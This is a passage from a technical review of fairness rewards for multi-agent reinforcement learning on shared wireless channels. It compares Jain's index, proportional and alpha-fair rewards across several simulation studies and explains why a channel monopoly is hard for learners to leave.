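This is positive whenever λ is below 1, so a monopolist earns more than it would under equal sharing, regardless of the number of agents. The table shows the two-agent case.

| λ | A's reward at monopoly | A's reward at equality | Share at which A earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 0.53 |

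The best share approaches one half as λ grows but never reaches it, because Jain's index is at its maximum under equal sharing and so is flat there. If A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the index falls by only 0.0004. λ would have to be about 25 to cancel A's gain of 0.01, and larger still for a smaller step.

A large λ creates a problem of its own, because the index ignores total throughput. With λ = 5, two agents that each succeed only once in 100 slots receive a reward of 5.01 each. If they instead filled the channel with a 90–10 split, they would receive 3.95 and 3.15. Both agents therefore receive more when almost no transmissions succeed than when the channel is full but shared unequally.

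*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) argues that a fairness score should always rise when some agents gain and none lose. Jain's index can fall instead. If two agents have 25 successes each and one gets 25 more, the index drops from 1 to 0.9. The alpha-fair scores always rise in such cases.

### Why a monopoly is hard to leave

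Now suppose A has succeeded in all of the last 100 slots and B in none. If A alone had idled in one slot, the counts would be 99 and 0. If B alone had tried to transmit in one slot, its packet would have collided with A's, and the counts would again be 99 and 0. Jain's index is 0.5 in every case, because it doesn't depend on the size of the only non-zero count. With n agents, it stays at 1/n. The fairness part of the reward therefore doesn't increase when either agent alone takes a first step toward sharing, while the throughput part of A's reward falls by 0.01.

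With the logarithmic reward, too, a change by one agent alone doesn't help. The two rewards lead to different results when exploration makes A idle and B transmit in the same slot.

| Reward | Change for A if A idles and B stays silent | Change for A if A idles and B transmits | How often B must transmit before A gains by idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share + index | −0.01 | +0.0001 | 50% of slots |
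| Own share + 20 × index | −0.01 | +0.19 | 5% of slots |
| Logarithmic, 1/m for the m-th success | −0.01 | +0.99 | 1% of slots |

With λ = 1, even a lucky coincidence barely changes A's reward. B would have to transmit half the time before A gained by yielding, which is as bad as under the total-throughput reward.

More agents make the problem worse. With ten agents, if A gives one slot in 100 to a starved agent, the index rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, so A loses 0.01 and gains 0.002λ. A's reward rises only if λ is above 5. In general, the first transfer raises the monopolist's reward only when λ exceeds n/2, although equal sharing would give it more reward than monopoly once λ exceeds 1. When λ is between these two values, a learner that changes its behaviour gradually would keep its monopoly, because the first step towards equal sharing lowers its reward.

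The starved agents have no incentive to change either. Their reward is λ/n whether they stay silent or collide, so any collision penalty makes silence the better choice. The reward in *IRIS* instead penalises each silent starved device in every slot of a monopoly, because that device has waited longer than the one that succeeds. The device's choice therefore affects its reward, but whether it transmits depends on how this penalty compares with the one for a collision.

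### A reward based on distance from the mean

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed an individual reward that avoids the preference for monopoly. They call it the fair-efficient reward:

reward of agent i = (ū / c) / (ε + |u_i / ū − 1|)

Here u_i is the average reward per step that agent i has collected from the environment since the start, and ū is the mean of u_i over all agents. The constant c is the largest reward an agent can collect in one step, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The numerator measures how well the agents use the resource, and the denominator measures how far u_i is from the mean, in either direction.

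Unlike the sum and the product above, this formula does not reward an agent for having more than the others. With two agents on a full channel and c = 1, each receives 5 under equal sharing. An agent with a share of 0.71 receives 0.97, and under a monopoly each agent receives 0.45. The peak at equality is sharp instead of flat, so even a small advantage substantially lowers an agent's reward.

Leaving a monopoly is still difficult. If the monopolist alone gives up a slot, ū falls in proportion to the monopolist's average u_i, so u_i/ū stays at n. If a starved agent alone transmits, it causes a collision, so its ratio stays at 0 and ū falls. Both changes lower everyone's reward. By the same calculation as before, B would have to transmit in about 26 per cent of slots before A gained by idling. This threshold is better than the one for Jain's index with λ = 1 but far worse than the one for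 the logarithmic reward.

Jiang and Lu prove that if all agents follow the policies that maximise their fair-efficient rewards, they use the resource fully and share it equally. The proof compares an unequal allocation with a better one that requires several agents to change their policies together. It therefore identifies the best joint outcome but doesn't show that agents will reach it by changing their policies one at a time.

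Their derivation also assumes that one agent hardly affects the mean, because self-interested agents will use up the resource anyway. That was reasonable in their main resource-sharing experiment, where two agents could not occupy the same place. On a slotted channel, however, one agent that transmits constantly can reduce everyone else's throughput to zero.

The formula also needs a positive mean. If collisions count as −1 and agents collide often enough early in training, ū becomes negative, and an agent gets a higher reward by moving further from the mean. A designer would have to measure utility by successes alone, and would still need a rule for when no agent has succeeded yet.

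### What the agents need to know

An agent cannot calculate the fair-efficient reward from its own acknowledgements, because the reward depends on the mean over all agents. In small groups, Jiang and Lu collect every agent's average. For larger groups, they use a gossip algorithm, in which each agent keeps an estimate of the mean and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' estimates. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the number of gossip rounds generally has to exceed the number of links between the two most distant agents. On a radio network, the gossip messages would also take up capacity.

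Jain's index requires even more information than the mean, because it also depends on who sent each packet. The mean depends only on the total number of successes and the number of agents, so a receiver that broadcasts its acknowledgements supplies most of what an agent needs to compute it.

An alpha-fair score needs less shared information because it is a sum with one term per agent. *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* (2026) uses the alpha-fair function in a reward that each device can compute locally. An agent's own term always rises with its own throughput, so a monopolist rewarded only for that term gains less from each further success but still has no reason to yield. The incentive to share comes from the other agents' terms, which a local reward leaves out.

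### One policy or several

Jiang and Lu found the fair-efficient reward hard for a single policy to learn because the best action in a given situation can change when the other agents' behaviour changes the mean. They built the Fair-Efficient Network, in which each agent has a controller and four sub-policies. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward and chooses a sub-policy every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy learns only to collect as much as possible. The other three learn to behave in varied ways that the controller can tell apart.

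They tested this design in three simulated tasks, with five training runs each:

- In job scheduling, four agents move on a 5 × 5 grid with one resource, and the agent standing on it receives 1 per step.
- In the "Matthew effect" task, ten agents hunt ghosts, and each catch makes an agent larger and faster.
- In the manufacturing plant, five agents collect gems to make different parts, and a product needs one part from each agent.

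The table gives the output and then the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' results divided by their mean. The coefficient is zero when all agents have equal results.

| Task and output | Own reward only | Fair-efficient reward, single policy | Fair-efficient reward, controller and sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling, use of the resource | 96%, 1.57 | 57%, 0.22 | 90%, 0.17 |
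| Matthew effect, ghosts caught | 791, 0.86 | 251, 0.06 | 830, 0.06 |
| Manufacturing plant, products | 19, 0.38 | 15, 0.18 | 48, 0.10 |

Job scheduling most closely resembles a shared channel. With only their own reward, the agents came close to a monopoly. The most successful one held the resource 88 per cent of the time on average, and the least successful never got it. Among four agents, a coefficient of variation of 1.57 corresponds to a Jain's index of about 0.35, where a monopoly would give 0.25. With the full design, the index was about 0.98.

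The middle column shows the results for agents trained on the reward with a single policy each. The reward prevented monopoly in all three tasks but greatly reduced output. In the manufacturing plant, the single-policy agents made fewer products than the selfish ones. In the Matthew effect task, they needed about 6,000 episodes to settle, compared with 300 for agents with sub-policies.

The sub-policies may help because they supply both parts of the change that a lone agent can't make. The sub-policy that collects as much as possible keeps starved agents trying, and the controller chooses it more often when an agent is below the mean. An agent above the mean tends to switch to another sub-policy and stays with it for at least 25 steps, which gives the others time to reach the resource. In a further test that fits this explanation, Jiang and Lu replaced the three varied sub-policies with random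 movement in the Matthew effect task, and the agents still caught 834 ghosts with a coefficient of 0.08. Staying out of the way for a while apparently mattered more than how an agent did it.

In the first two tasks, however, all agents shared one set of network weights, so agents learned separately only in the manufacturing plant task. None of the tasks had destructive collisions.

Jiang and Lu also compared their reward with inequity aversion, an older approach that *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes. This approach lowers each agent's reward by α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it, and by β times the average amount by which it is ahead of others. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, job-scheduling agents used the resource 72 per cent of the time, and the coefficient was 0.69.

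On a slotted channel, these settings would give a monopolist little reason to yield, because being ahead would reduce its reward by only 5 per cent. Destroying the monopolist's packet narrows the gap, so a starved agent would benefit from every collision it caused and could break up the monopoly by jamming the channel.

Zimmer and colleagues compared the Fair-Efficient Network with their own method, which trains agents on a fair score for the whole group. In the Matthew effect task, one version of their method was both more productive and more equal. In a simulation of nine road junctions, the Fair-Efficient Network did not converge and had the longest total waiting time of any method, although its waiting times were more equal than those of random control. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that its good equality scores may partly result from low output. They also object that it assumes all agents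 have equal access to the resource, which is untrue of junctions with different amounts of traffic. The junction test is less informative about the reward, because waiting times count as negative rewards and the network's reward formula does not work with a negative mean without rescaling.

### A penalty on learned sending rates

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, varied the strength of a fairness penalty directly. They studied Aurora, a program that learns how fast to send data over an Internet connection. Two data flows share one link, and if they send too fast, a queue builds up and packets are eventually lost. The penalty applies to a flow that exceeds its estimated fair share:

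new reward = old reward − λ × max(0, throughput − estimated capacity / number of flows)

The penalty uses a threshold, not Jain's index. The flow estimates the capacity from its own sending data, so flows don't need to exchange messages, but the threshold may not match the true fair share. Mbrice and Liu trained a separate model for each λ and tested it against an unmodified Aurora flow in 50 episodes. Flow 0 started 50 steps before the other flow.

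| Penalty weight λ | Jain's index | Penalised flow (Mbps) | Unmodified flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Fairness improved as the penalty grew to 2, but collapsed as the penalty grew further. At λ = 5, the flow with the penalty took almost 90 per cent of the traffic. Total throughput was nearly the same in all rows.

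Mbrice and Liu suggest that the strongly penalised flow learned to exploit its head start. It faces no penalty while alone, so it can ramp up quickly and hold its position, and the newcomer never recovers. They recommend applying the penalty from the first step or calculating it afterwards, once it is clear which flows were competing. They did not test either remedy, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

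Two unmodified Aurora flows, trained with no fairness penalty, had an index of 0.901, higher than any setting in the table. The rise from 0.806 to 0.876 under a stronger penalty therefore recovered only part of the fairness lost under a weak one. Mbrice and Liu had expected a less fair starting point because the paper on Astraea, another learned controller, had reported severe unfairness between Aurora flows.

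The penalty also transferred badly to a different opponent. Unmodified Aurora took 9.5 times as much bandwidth as CUBIC, a standard controller that does not learn. Aurora with λ = 2 took 13 times as much.

This is weak evidence about penalties in general. *Fair-Aurora* is a course report that uses a simplified simulator and a single training run per setting. The drop at λ = 5 is much larger than variation between episodes would explain, but one unlucky training run could have caused it. Only one of the two flows had the penalty, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when every agent has it.

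### Fairness as a constraint

Instead of choosing λ, a designer can choose the lowest acceptable value of Jain's index and let the training procedure find the weight. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, do this for teams in which every agent receives the same reward. If τ is the required value, the agents learn from

task reward − λ × (τ − Jain's index)

The weight λ starts at 0 and has a maximum of 20. It rises while the index is below τ and falls while the index is above τ.

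For any given λ, the term λτ is a constant and does not affect which action is best, so the agents learn from the task reward plus λ times the index, as before. The method corrects a λ that is too small. On a shared channel, the index would still not respond when only one agent changes its behavior at a monopoly, but a rising λ would make lucky coincidences count for more, as in the two-agent example.

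Ekpo and colleagues also show that the workload divisions that meet the requirement form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable divisions is also acceptable. This would guarantee a well-behaved optimisation if the agents' policies also formed a convex set. The researchers acknowledge that neural network policies do not, so training may end at a solution that is only locally optimal.

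The experiment simulated three agents resuscitating a patient, with five training runs per setting. The index measures how evenly the agents divided the completed tasks.

| Method | Task success | Jain's index | Episodes meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.83 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 | – |
| Constraint, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
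| Constraint, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Constraint, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Constraint, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With three agents, the fairness index is 0.33 when one agent does all the work, and even a fixed penalty of 30 left it below 0.5. The strictest constraint raised it to 0.93, with the weight λ at its maximum of 20. Since 20 is less than 30, a larger final weight can't explain the difference. Increasing λ gradually may have helped, or the fixed penalty may have measured imbalance differently.

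The last column contradicts the one before it, because the average could not be 0.67 if 99 per cent of episodes had an index of at least 0.75. The same problem occurs at τ = 0.65. The two columns must measure different things, so the claim of near-perfect compliance needs clarification. The values near 0.33 are also uncertain, because their spread of 0.10 implies results below the lowest possible index. Episodes in which nobody completed a task may have counted as 0.

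Ekpo and colleagues trained all the agents together with QMIX, which uses information about the whole team during training, so these results are only indirect evidence about agents that learn alone.

*Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) leaves the index out of the agents' rewards. In its example, two agents with packet buffers share a channel of limited capacity. Each agent's reward depends on its own deliveries, with penalties for exceeding the capacity and for a full buffer. Jain's index appears only in the reward of a designer, who recommends actions to both agents. No agent is then rewarded for a number it cannot change alone, but the network needs a coordinator.

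### Hand-written fairness rewards

In *HYPRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) compared hand-written fairness rewards with one derived from a formal specification. Two agents move on a 4 × 4 grid with a single resource, and each episode lasts 100 steps. The hand-written rewards give a bonus when either agent gets the resource and a penalty when one agent is more than 10 units ahead. Hsu and colleagues tried four combinations of bonus and penalty: 2 and −1, 20 and −5, 10 and −5, and 5 and −5.

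None of them achieved both full use and equal shares in ten runs. The first led to the highest possible average use but left a large gap between the agents. The other three narrowed the gap without closing it.

The agents may fail to share because the first step towards equal sharing lowers the reward, as it does in a monopoly on the channel. If the two parts of the reward are added together, an agent that is far ahead and keeps the resource still earns 1, 15, 5 or 0 per step, depending on the combination. If it steps aside before the other agent arrives, the reward is −1 or −5. Equal sharing would avoid the penalty, but the penalty is all or nothing, so reducing a lead from 60 to 50 earns no credit.

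The alternative reward came from a formula requiring that both agents keep getting the resource and that their totals never differ by 10 or more. HYPRL converts such a formula into a number measuring how far the agents are from satisfying it. After 400 episodes, the gap had almost disappeared, and by the end each agent received about 40 to 45 units per episode out of an ideal 50.

This number depends on the absolute gap between the agents, whereas Jain's index depends only on proportions. When an agent that is far ahead pauses, the gap stops growing even if no other agent takes the resource, so one agent can affect the number by changing its behavior alone. That may have helped, though Hsu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They also note that their method doesn't yet support agents that learn without access to global observations and rewards.

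### How many direct cases are there?

A limited literature search found no experiment in which rewarding each agent for Jain's index produced a complete monopoly. The argument that such a reward can fail therefore rests on the calculations above and on related experiments that differ from this case in important ways. In *Fair-Aurora*, the penalty used a threshold and applied to one flow. In the hospital simulation, the agents shared a reward and trained together.

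*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* reports a similar case, a Wi-Fi simulation in which a shared reward left the middle one of three access points starved. Every access point received the sum of log(1/recent throughput) over all the access points that had just succeeded, so a success by a starved access point was worth much more than one by a busy one.

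That outcome was far from the best available under the reward. If the two outer access points each succeed in 80 per cent of slots, their simultaneous successes earn 0.45 in total. A single success by the middle one, at a throughput of 5 per cent, would earn 3.0. The study attributes the failure to the agents having little incentive to explore, because they all keep receiving a positive reward while the middle one is silent. Both neighbours might have had to reduce their power at once for the middle one to succeed.

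A fairness reward did help in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where three agents had to travel to different goals. Adding the reward to a fair assignment of goals improved fairness without a large loss of efficiency. But an agent in that task can usually shorten or lengthen its own journey without waiting for another to give way, whereas a starved agent on a shared channel gets a packet through only if the monopolist is idle.

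## Experiments with rewards shared by all agents

A designer can also give every agent the same reward, calculated from what the whole network achieves. A monopolist then earns no more than the agents it keeps off the channel, so it has nothing to gain by shutting them out. Yet one agent still often monopolizes the channel, even when the reward includes a fairness term. The outcome depends largely on how the reward changes when a single agent gives way and on how much help the agents get with coordination.

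### One network and three rewards

Naparstek and Cohen (2017), in *Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Spectrum Access in Multichannel Wireless Networks*, trained the same kind of neural network on different rewards. This was the first version of the work, and they added their theorems later. The network's memory layer summarises a user's past actions and acknowledgements. The network estimates the value of idling and of transmitting on each channel, and the user then picks an action with the softmax rule.

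The table shows the pattern that appeared in about 80 per cent of runs. Jain's index follows from the pattern.

| Reward | Network | Typical outcome | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-throughput | 4 users, 2 channels | One user transmits on each channel in every slot, and the other two never transmit | 0.50 |
| Own-success | 3 users, 2 channels | One user has a channel to itself, and the other two alternate on the second | 0.89 |

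The networks differ in size, so the two index values are not directly comparable. But if one user had monopolised each channel in the smaller network, the index would have been 0.67, so the own-success users shared more than they would have under monopoly.

Turn-taking and monopoly earn the same total-throughput reward, yet training mostly produced monopoly. Naparstek and Cohen describe monopoly as the simpler policy. Users that take turns have to coordinate when they transmit, whereas under monopoly each user always transmits or always idles.

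The extended version adds the proportional-fairness reward and a network of 100 users on 50 channels. With the total-throughput reward, often only some users transmitted. With the own-success reward, every user got a share, but the shares were unequal. With the proportional-fairness reward, users often shared the channels almost equally. This reward also gave the highest average logarithm of throughput, above that of a method in which users exchange messages to reach proportionally fair rates.

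The only overall figure Naparstek and Cohen give for these experiments is that users reached a Pareto-optimal outcome, with no collisions or empty slots, in about 80 per cent of runs. Under the total-throughput reward, such outcomes include monopolies, so the figure doesn't measure how often users shared fairly. For the proportional-fairness reward, they give no frequency more precise than "often".

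In separate groups of 3 to 11 users on a single channel, throughput reached almost 0.8 under all three rewards, so measuring throughput alone would not have revealed the difference. Slotted Aloha with the best transmission probability achieves between 0.385 and 0.45 in groups of that size.

### Paying for each success as it happens

The proportional-fairness reward in these experiments is the 1/m version, which users receive at each success instead of at the end of a run. Naparstek and Cohen used training runs of 50 slots and discounted future rewards by 5 per cent per slot, so a reward in the last slot would have counted for 8 per cent of its value in the first.

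From the tenth success onwards, the sum of these payments differs from the logarithm plus a constant by less than 0.05. For a user with no successes, the logarithm is minus infinity, while the sum is 0. The finite value helps training, because a network cannot learn from an infinite loss but can learn that the first success is worth 1. According to Naparstek and Cohen, the modified reward made the users' rates significantly fairer.

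### What central training contributes

In these experiments, a central unit trained one network for all users, so they did not learn separately. It made 10,000 updates, each based on 16 runs of 50 slots, for a total of eight million simulated slots. Only the central unit needed the success counts.

Central training also changes the effect of the own-success reward. All users have the same network weights, so an update that makes one user transmit more in a given situation makes every user do so. Suppose five users share a channel and each transmits in 95 per cent of slots. Each user then succeeds in about six slots out of a million. If the shared network lowers the transmission rate, all five users gain, so training moves away from constant collisions. Naparstek and Cohen prove that the probability of ending in such a deadlock approaches zero as the number of users grows. An agent that learns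 alone gets no comparable signal, because when it transmits less, the others benefit.

Zhang and colleagues' standard learners, which trained separately and were each rewarded for their own success, monopolised every band, whereas Naparstek and Cohen's users trained together and took turns on the channel they had to share. Joint training may not fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for collisions from the reward.

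### DLMA and its coordinator

DLMA, the learner reimplemented for the *KISS* experiments, has one version for total throughput and another for alpha-fairness. Yu, Wang and Liew (2017) designed it in *Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* for radios that share a channel with others following different rules. In the total-throughput version, each node trains its own network. The node receives a reward of 1 in every slot that carries a packet, regardless of which radio sent it, and 0 otherwise.

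A silent node therefore earns the full reward while another node transmits. This may explain why DLMA was unfair in the *KISS* experiments, if those experiments kept this reward. Zhao and Dai's bandits locked in permanently under the same reward.

Yu and colleagues saw the same problem. They simulated three DLMA nodes alongside one node that transmitted in two fixed slots out of every ten and two Aloha nodes that each transmitted at random in a tenth of all slots. Total throughput came close to the best possible. That maximum is about 0.81 because the Aloha nodes cause collisions in the remaining slots. But one DLMA node could take every slot that the fixed-schedule node left free, and the other two DLMA nodes and both Aloha nodes then got nothing. This result led Yu and colleagues to develop the alpha-fair version.

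Ordinary Q-learning estimates a sum of future rewards, but an alpha-fair score is not a sum over slots. The alpha-fair version therefore keeps a separate estimate of future successes for each outside node and one for the DLMA nodes as a group. It combines these estimates into the alpha-fair score only when choosing an action.

In an example with α = 1, two DLMA nodes share the channel with one outside node. The table shows the learner's expected reward for each action.

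| Action now | Expected successes of the two DLMA nodes together | Expected successes of the outside node | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DLMA node transmits | 8 | 1 | 2 ln 4 + ln 1 = 2.8 |
| Both wait | 6 | 3 | 2 ln 3 + ln 3 = 3.3 |

The total is nine successes either way, but the logarithmic score is higher if both wait, so the outside node gets the slot.

The calculation treats the DLMA nodes as one agent and assumes that they divide their successes equally. A central gateway makes both assumptions true. It trains the network, decides in each slot whether one of its nodes should transmit, and picks that node in rotation. Without the gateway, the nodes could all compute that one of them should transmit, and then collide. The DLMA nodes thus share equally because of the rotation, while the gateway learns how much of the channel to leave to nodes that don't use DLMA.

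*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (Yu, Liew and Wang, 2020) presents a later design without the gateway, in which each user is an agent. Each agent first decides whether any user in its network should transmit, and if so, then decides whether to transmit itself. The users avoided all collisions with one another when they all received the same feedback, including when they all lost the same messages. When each user lost messages independently, collisions became much rarer but did not disappear. This suggests that the users coordinate by drawing the same conclusions from the same information, which works only as long as their information matches.

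### A shared reward that makes the leader stop

*Learning-based Autonomous Channel Access in the Presence of Hidden Terminals* (Shao, Cai and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison between two shared fairness rewards. Hidden terminals are devices that can reach the same access point but can't hear one another, so they may start transmitting in the middle of each other's packets. In this study, a packet lasts five slots, and a terminal must hear one idle slot before it transmits.

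Shao and colleagues wanted to maximise an alpha-fair score. When they gave this score as a reward at the end of each run, the terminals had difficulty learning good policies. They then tried two rewards that arrive in every slot, both based on each terminal's successes in the last 40 slots. One is the alpha-fair score itself, calculated over those 40 slots. The other follows a set of rules and depends on the gap between the terminals with the most and the fewest successes:

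- +1 for a success if the gap is at most one packet
- +1 for a success by the terminal with the fewest successes if the gap is larger
- −1 for a success by any other terminal if the gap is larger
- −1 for a collision
- 0 if no terminal transmits

In these experiments, all terminals receive the same reward. Shao and colleagues compared the rule-based and alpha-fair rewards on two terminals that could hear each other, so this comparison involved no hidden terminals. Under the rule-based reward, the terminals shared the channel equally and reached the best possible fairness score. Under the alpha-fair reward, total throughput was also at its maximum, but in a typical run one terminal monopolised the channel.

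On the scale used, 0 means the terminals never transmit and 1 means they take turns perfectly. The rule-based reward scored up to 47 per cent higher than the alpha-fair reward, which puts the alpha-fair average at about 0.68. A complete monopoly scores 0.56 on this scale, so some alpha-fair runs probably ended in something better than a monopoly.

The alpha-fair reward rises steeply when a starved terminal gets through. In their evaluation, Shao and colleagues add 0.001 to each throughput before taking the logarithm. With that offset, a single packet in 40 slots raises terminal B's term from −6.9 to −2.1. But B's packet arrives only if terminal A happens to wait when B starts, and as A becomes more certain to transmit, this becomes too rare to learn from. The effect of an action is also spread over the next 40 slots and mixed with everything else that happens in them.

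The rule-based reward changes what A can achieve alone. The table shows the reward for both terminals when A is two or more packets ahead.

| | B transmits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A transmits | −1 | −1 |
| A waits | +1 | 0 |

A does better by waiting, whatever B does. B loses nothing by transmitting if A transmits too, and gains if A waits, so monopoly is no longer an equilibrium. If B stayed silent anyway, A could profitably send only about two packets in every 40 slots, which would leave most of the channel free for B to discover.

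The drawback is that a useful packet from the leading terminal scores as badly as a collision. Both rewards are collective and are computed from the same 40 slots of success counts, but only this one gives a monopolist a reason to pause before any other agent changes its behavior.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the rule-based reward works because terminals can earn it as soon as their success counts are roughly equal, which helps early in training, when policies change quickly. In a network of four terminals that could all hear one another, throughputs were almost equal and the average delay was 0.44 milliseconds, compared with 8.23 milliseconds under the standard Wi-Fi protocol. In one four-terminal network with a hidden terminal, average fairness remained 10 per cent below the optimum. They also found that good policies were harder to reach with more terminals, partly because a larger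 network needs a longer window.

### The badly placed access point

In the simulation in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, three Wi-Fi access points shared a reward whose fairness term never penalized the group for a success. This reward left the middle access point starved, although each access point trained its own networks. The table compares that reward with two others. Total throughput can exceed 1 because several access points can succeed at the same time.

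| Reward | Total throughput | Middle access point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes, shared | About 1.8 | Starved |
| Sum of log(1/recent throughput) over successful access points, shared | About 1.6 | Starved |
| The same sum plus an individual penalty | About 1.5 | Slightly below its neighbours |

Under the logarithmic reward, an access point with throughput u earns log(1/u) in a fraction u of the steps, so it contributes u log(1/u) per step on average. This contribution is 0.18 at a throughput of 0.8 and 0.35 at 0.5. Three access points at 0.5 each would therefore together earn 1.04 per step, nearly three times as much as two at 0.8 with a silent one between them.

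A short planning horizon may help explain why the agents missed this outcome. They discount future rewards by half at every step, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value. Each success raises recent throughput and so reduces the value of later successes, but agents with this discount give that loss little weight. For them every success is worth taking, because log(1/u) is positive for any throughput u below 1.

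Under the individual penalty, each access point loses an amount proportional to its own transmission power and to the number of other access points whose packets failed. Suppose the middle one transmits and fails while both neighbours succeed at full power. Each neighbour loses 1, and the middle one loses nothing. The middle one can therefore keep trying without penalty, and each failed attempt gives its neighbours a reason to lower their power. FSRL, the individual reward designed by Zhang and colleagues, is similarly asymmetric because a long-silent agent is not penalised for its first collision with a monopolist.

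Each access point learned to predict the shared reward and the individual penalty separately and then combined the two predictions with fixed weights. Sharing the channel equally reduced throughput by about 0.3 units, from the 1.8 that the agents achieved when they were rewarded only for the number of successes. This result comes from a single layout, chosen to show the effect, so the loss may be larger or smaller in others.

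### Two fairness rewards with one controller

In another Wi-Fi simulation, a reward based on Jain's index led to more equality than proportional fairness did. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Next Generation of Multi-AP Coordinated Spatial Reuse* (Chen, Talarico and colleagues, 2026) simulated six access points in a 125 by 75 metre open office. It compared two rewards with an earlier bandit method that aims only to maximise the total data rate.

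| Method | Jain's index |
|---|---|
| Earlier method, total data rate | 0.709 |
| New method, proportional fairness | 0.92 |
| New method, weighted sum of data rate and Jain's index | 0.97 |

The proportional-fairness reward is the sum of the logarithms of the access points' data rates. The weighted-sum reward is 0.02 times the total data rate plus 0.98 times Jain's index. The index's influence on this reward depends on the unit of the data rate, which Chen and colleagues do not state. If the unit were megabits per second, a total rate of 200 would make the first term 4, while the second could be at most 0.98. The very equal result suggests that Chen and colleagues scaled the rate down.

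Proportional fairness equalises data rates only if every access point can use the channel equally well. If two access points share the airtime, and one can send 100 megabits per second and the other 50, the sum of the logarithms of their rates is highest when each gets half the time. They then get 50 and 25, and Jain's index is 0.90. To equalise the rates, the slower one needs two thirds of the time. Both then get 33, and the total drops from 75 to 67. Chen and colleagues likewise found a slightly higher total data rate under proportional fairness and more equality under the weighted sum. Learning also settled faster with the proportional-fairness reward.

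Rewarding Jain's index is risky for independent learners because no single agent can raise it by leaving a monopoly. A central controller avoids this problem here because it chooses the transmitters, their power and their data rates, so it can silence one access point and start another in a single decision. The design also builds in some fairness by having the access points take turns as the lead transmitter. The fairness reward only adjusts the minimum data rate that the leader must receive, and a second layer of the algorithm then searches for the highest total rate. The rise from 0.709 to 0.92 reflects this new design as well as the new reward, because the earlier method did not adjust power and data rates in the same way. Differences in design affect the comparison between 0.92 and 0.97 less.

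### Who counts the successes?

The fairness rewards require a record of who sent each packet. This is easy on a channel with a single receiver, because the receiver gets every successful packet and could include the reward in its acknowledgement. In the hidden-terminal study, the access point counts the successes and calculates the reward.

When there are several receivers, the counts have to be collected from all of them. The 2020 version of DLMA assumes a separate control network that tells each access point how well users elsewhere have done. Chen and colleagues connect all access points to their controller. In the three-access-point simulation, agents exchange short summaries of what they have observed, which use about 0.04 of the 68.8 megabits per second that each access point's link can carry. To calculate the shared reward, the agents also need to know which of the others succeeded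 and how much each has sent recently.

These messages can get lost, so Yu and colleagues repeat each reward in several later slots. An agent that missed a reward can then still learn from it.

### Telling one's own effect from everyone else's

An agent with a shared reward also has to work out how much of it resulted from its own action, which is called the credit assignment problem. In Naparstek and Cohen's network with 50 channels, a user affects at most one channel per slot, but the total-throughput reward adds up the successes on all 50. If the channels vary independently, the variance of the reward is 50 times that of the success on a single channel, so a user learning alone would need about 50 times as many slots to measure its own effect equally well. Central training compensates with more data, because each simulated slot provides a training example for each of the 100 users.

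In the hidden-terminal study, the access point trains a second network to predict the reward from the recent history of all terminals. It broadcasts the difference between the actual and the predicted reward, which each terminal uses to update its policy. Subtracting the prediction removes the predictable part of the reward's variation. But every terminal receives the same difference, so the method doesn't show which terminal caused it.

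A difference reward is more specific to each agent, which receives the group's reward minus what the group would have received if that agent had idled. The table gives the difference rewards on a slotted channel for an agent with m earlier successes that may collide with one other agent with M earlier successes.

| Event | Total-throughput reward | Logarithmic reward (1/m version) |
|---|---|---|
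| The agent succeeds | 1 | 1/(m + 1) |
| The agent collides with the other one | −1 | −1/(M + 1) |
| The agent idles | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is identical to an own-success reward with a collision penalty of 1, for which game theory predicts monopoly. Solving the credit problem for a total-throughput reward therefore brings back the reward that leads to monopoly. In the last column, the incentives depend on which agent is ahead. If one agent has 100 successes and the other has none, the agent with none gains 1 by getting through and loses only 0.01 by colliding, while the monopolist gains 0.01 from another success and loses 1 by blocking the newcomer. A difference reward thus preserves the incentives of the shared reward it starts from. It also requires the receiver to identify the agents in a collision, which the basic slotted channel does not allow.

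Learning from shared rewards can be slow, though none of these studies compared its speed with that of learning from individual rewards with everything else equal. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, collisions became rare within the first 0.2 seconds of simulated time, but throughput was low because the terminals had learned to avoid the penalty by hardly transmitting. They became more active and started to earn positive rewards only later.

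### Spreading the reward without a centre

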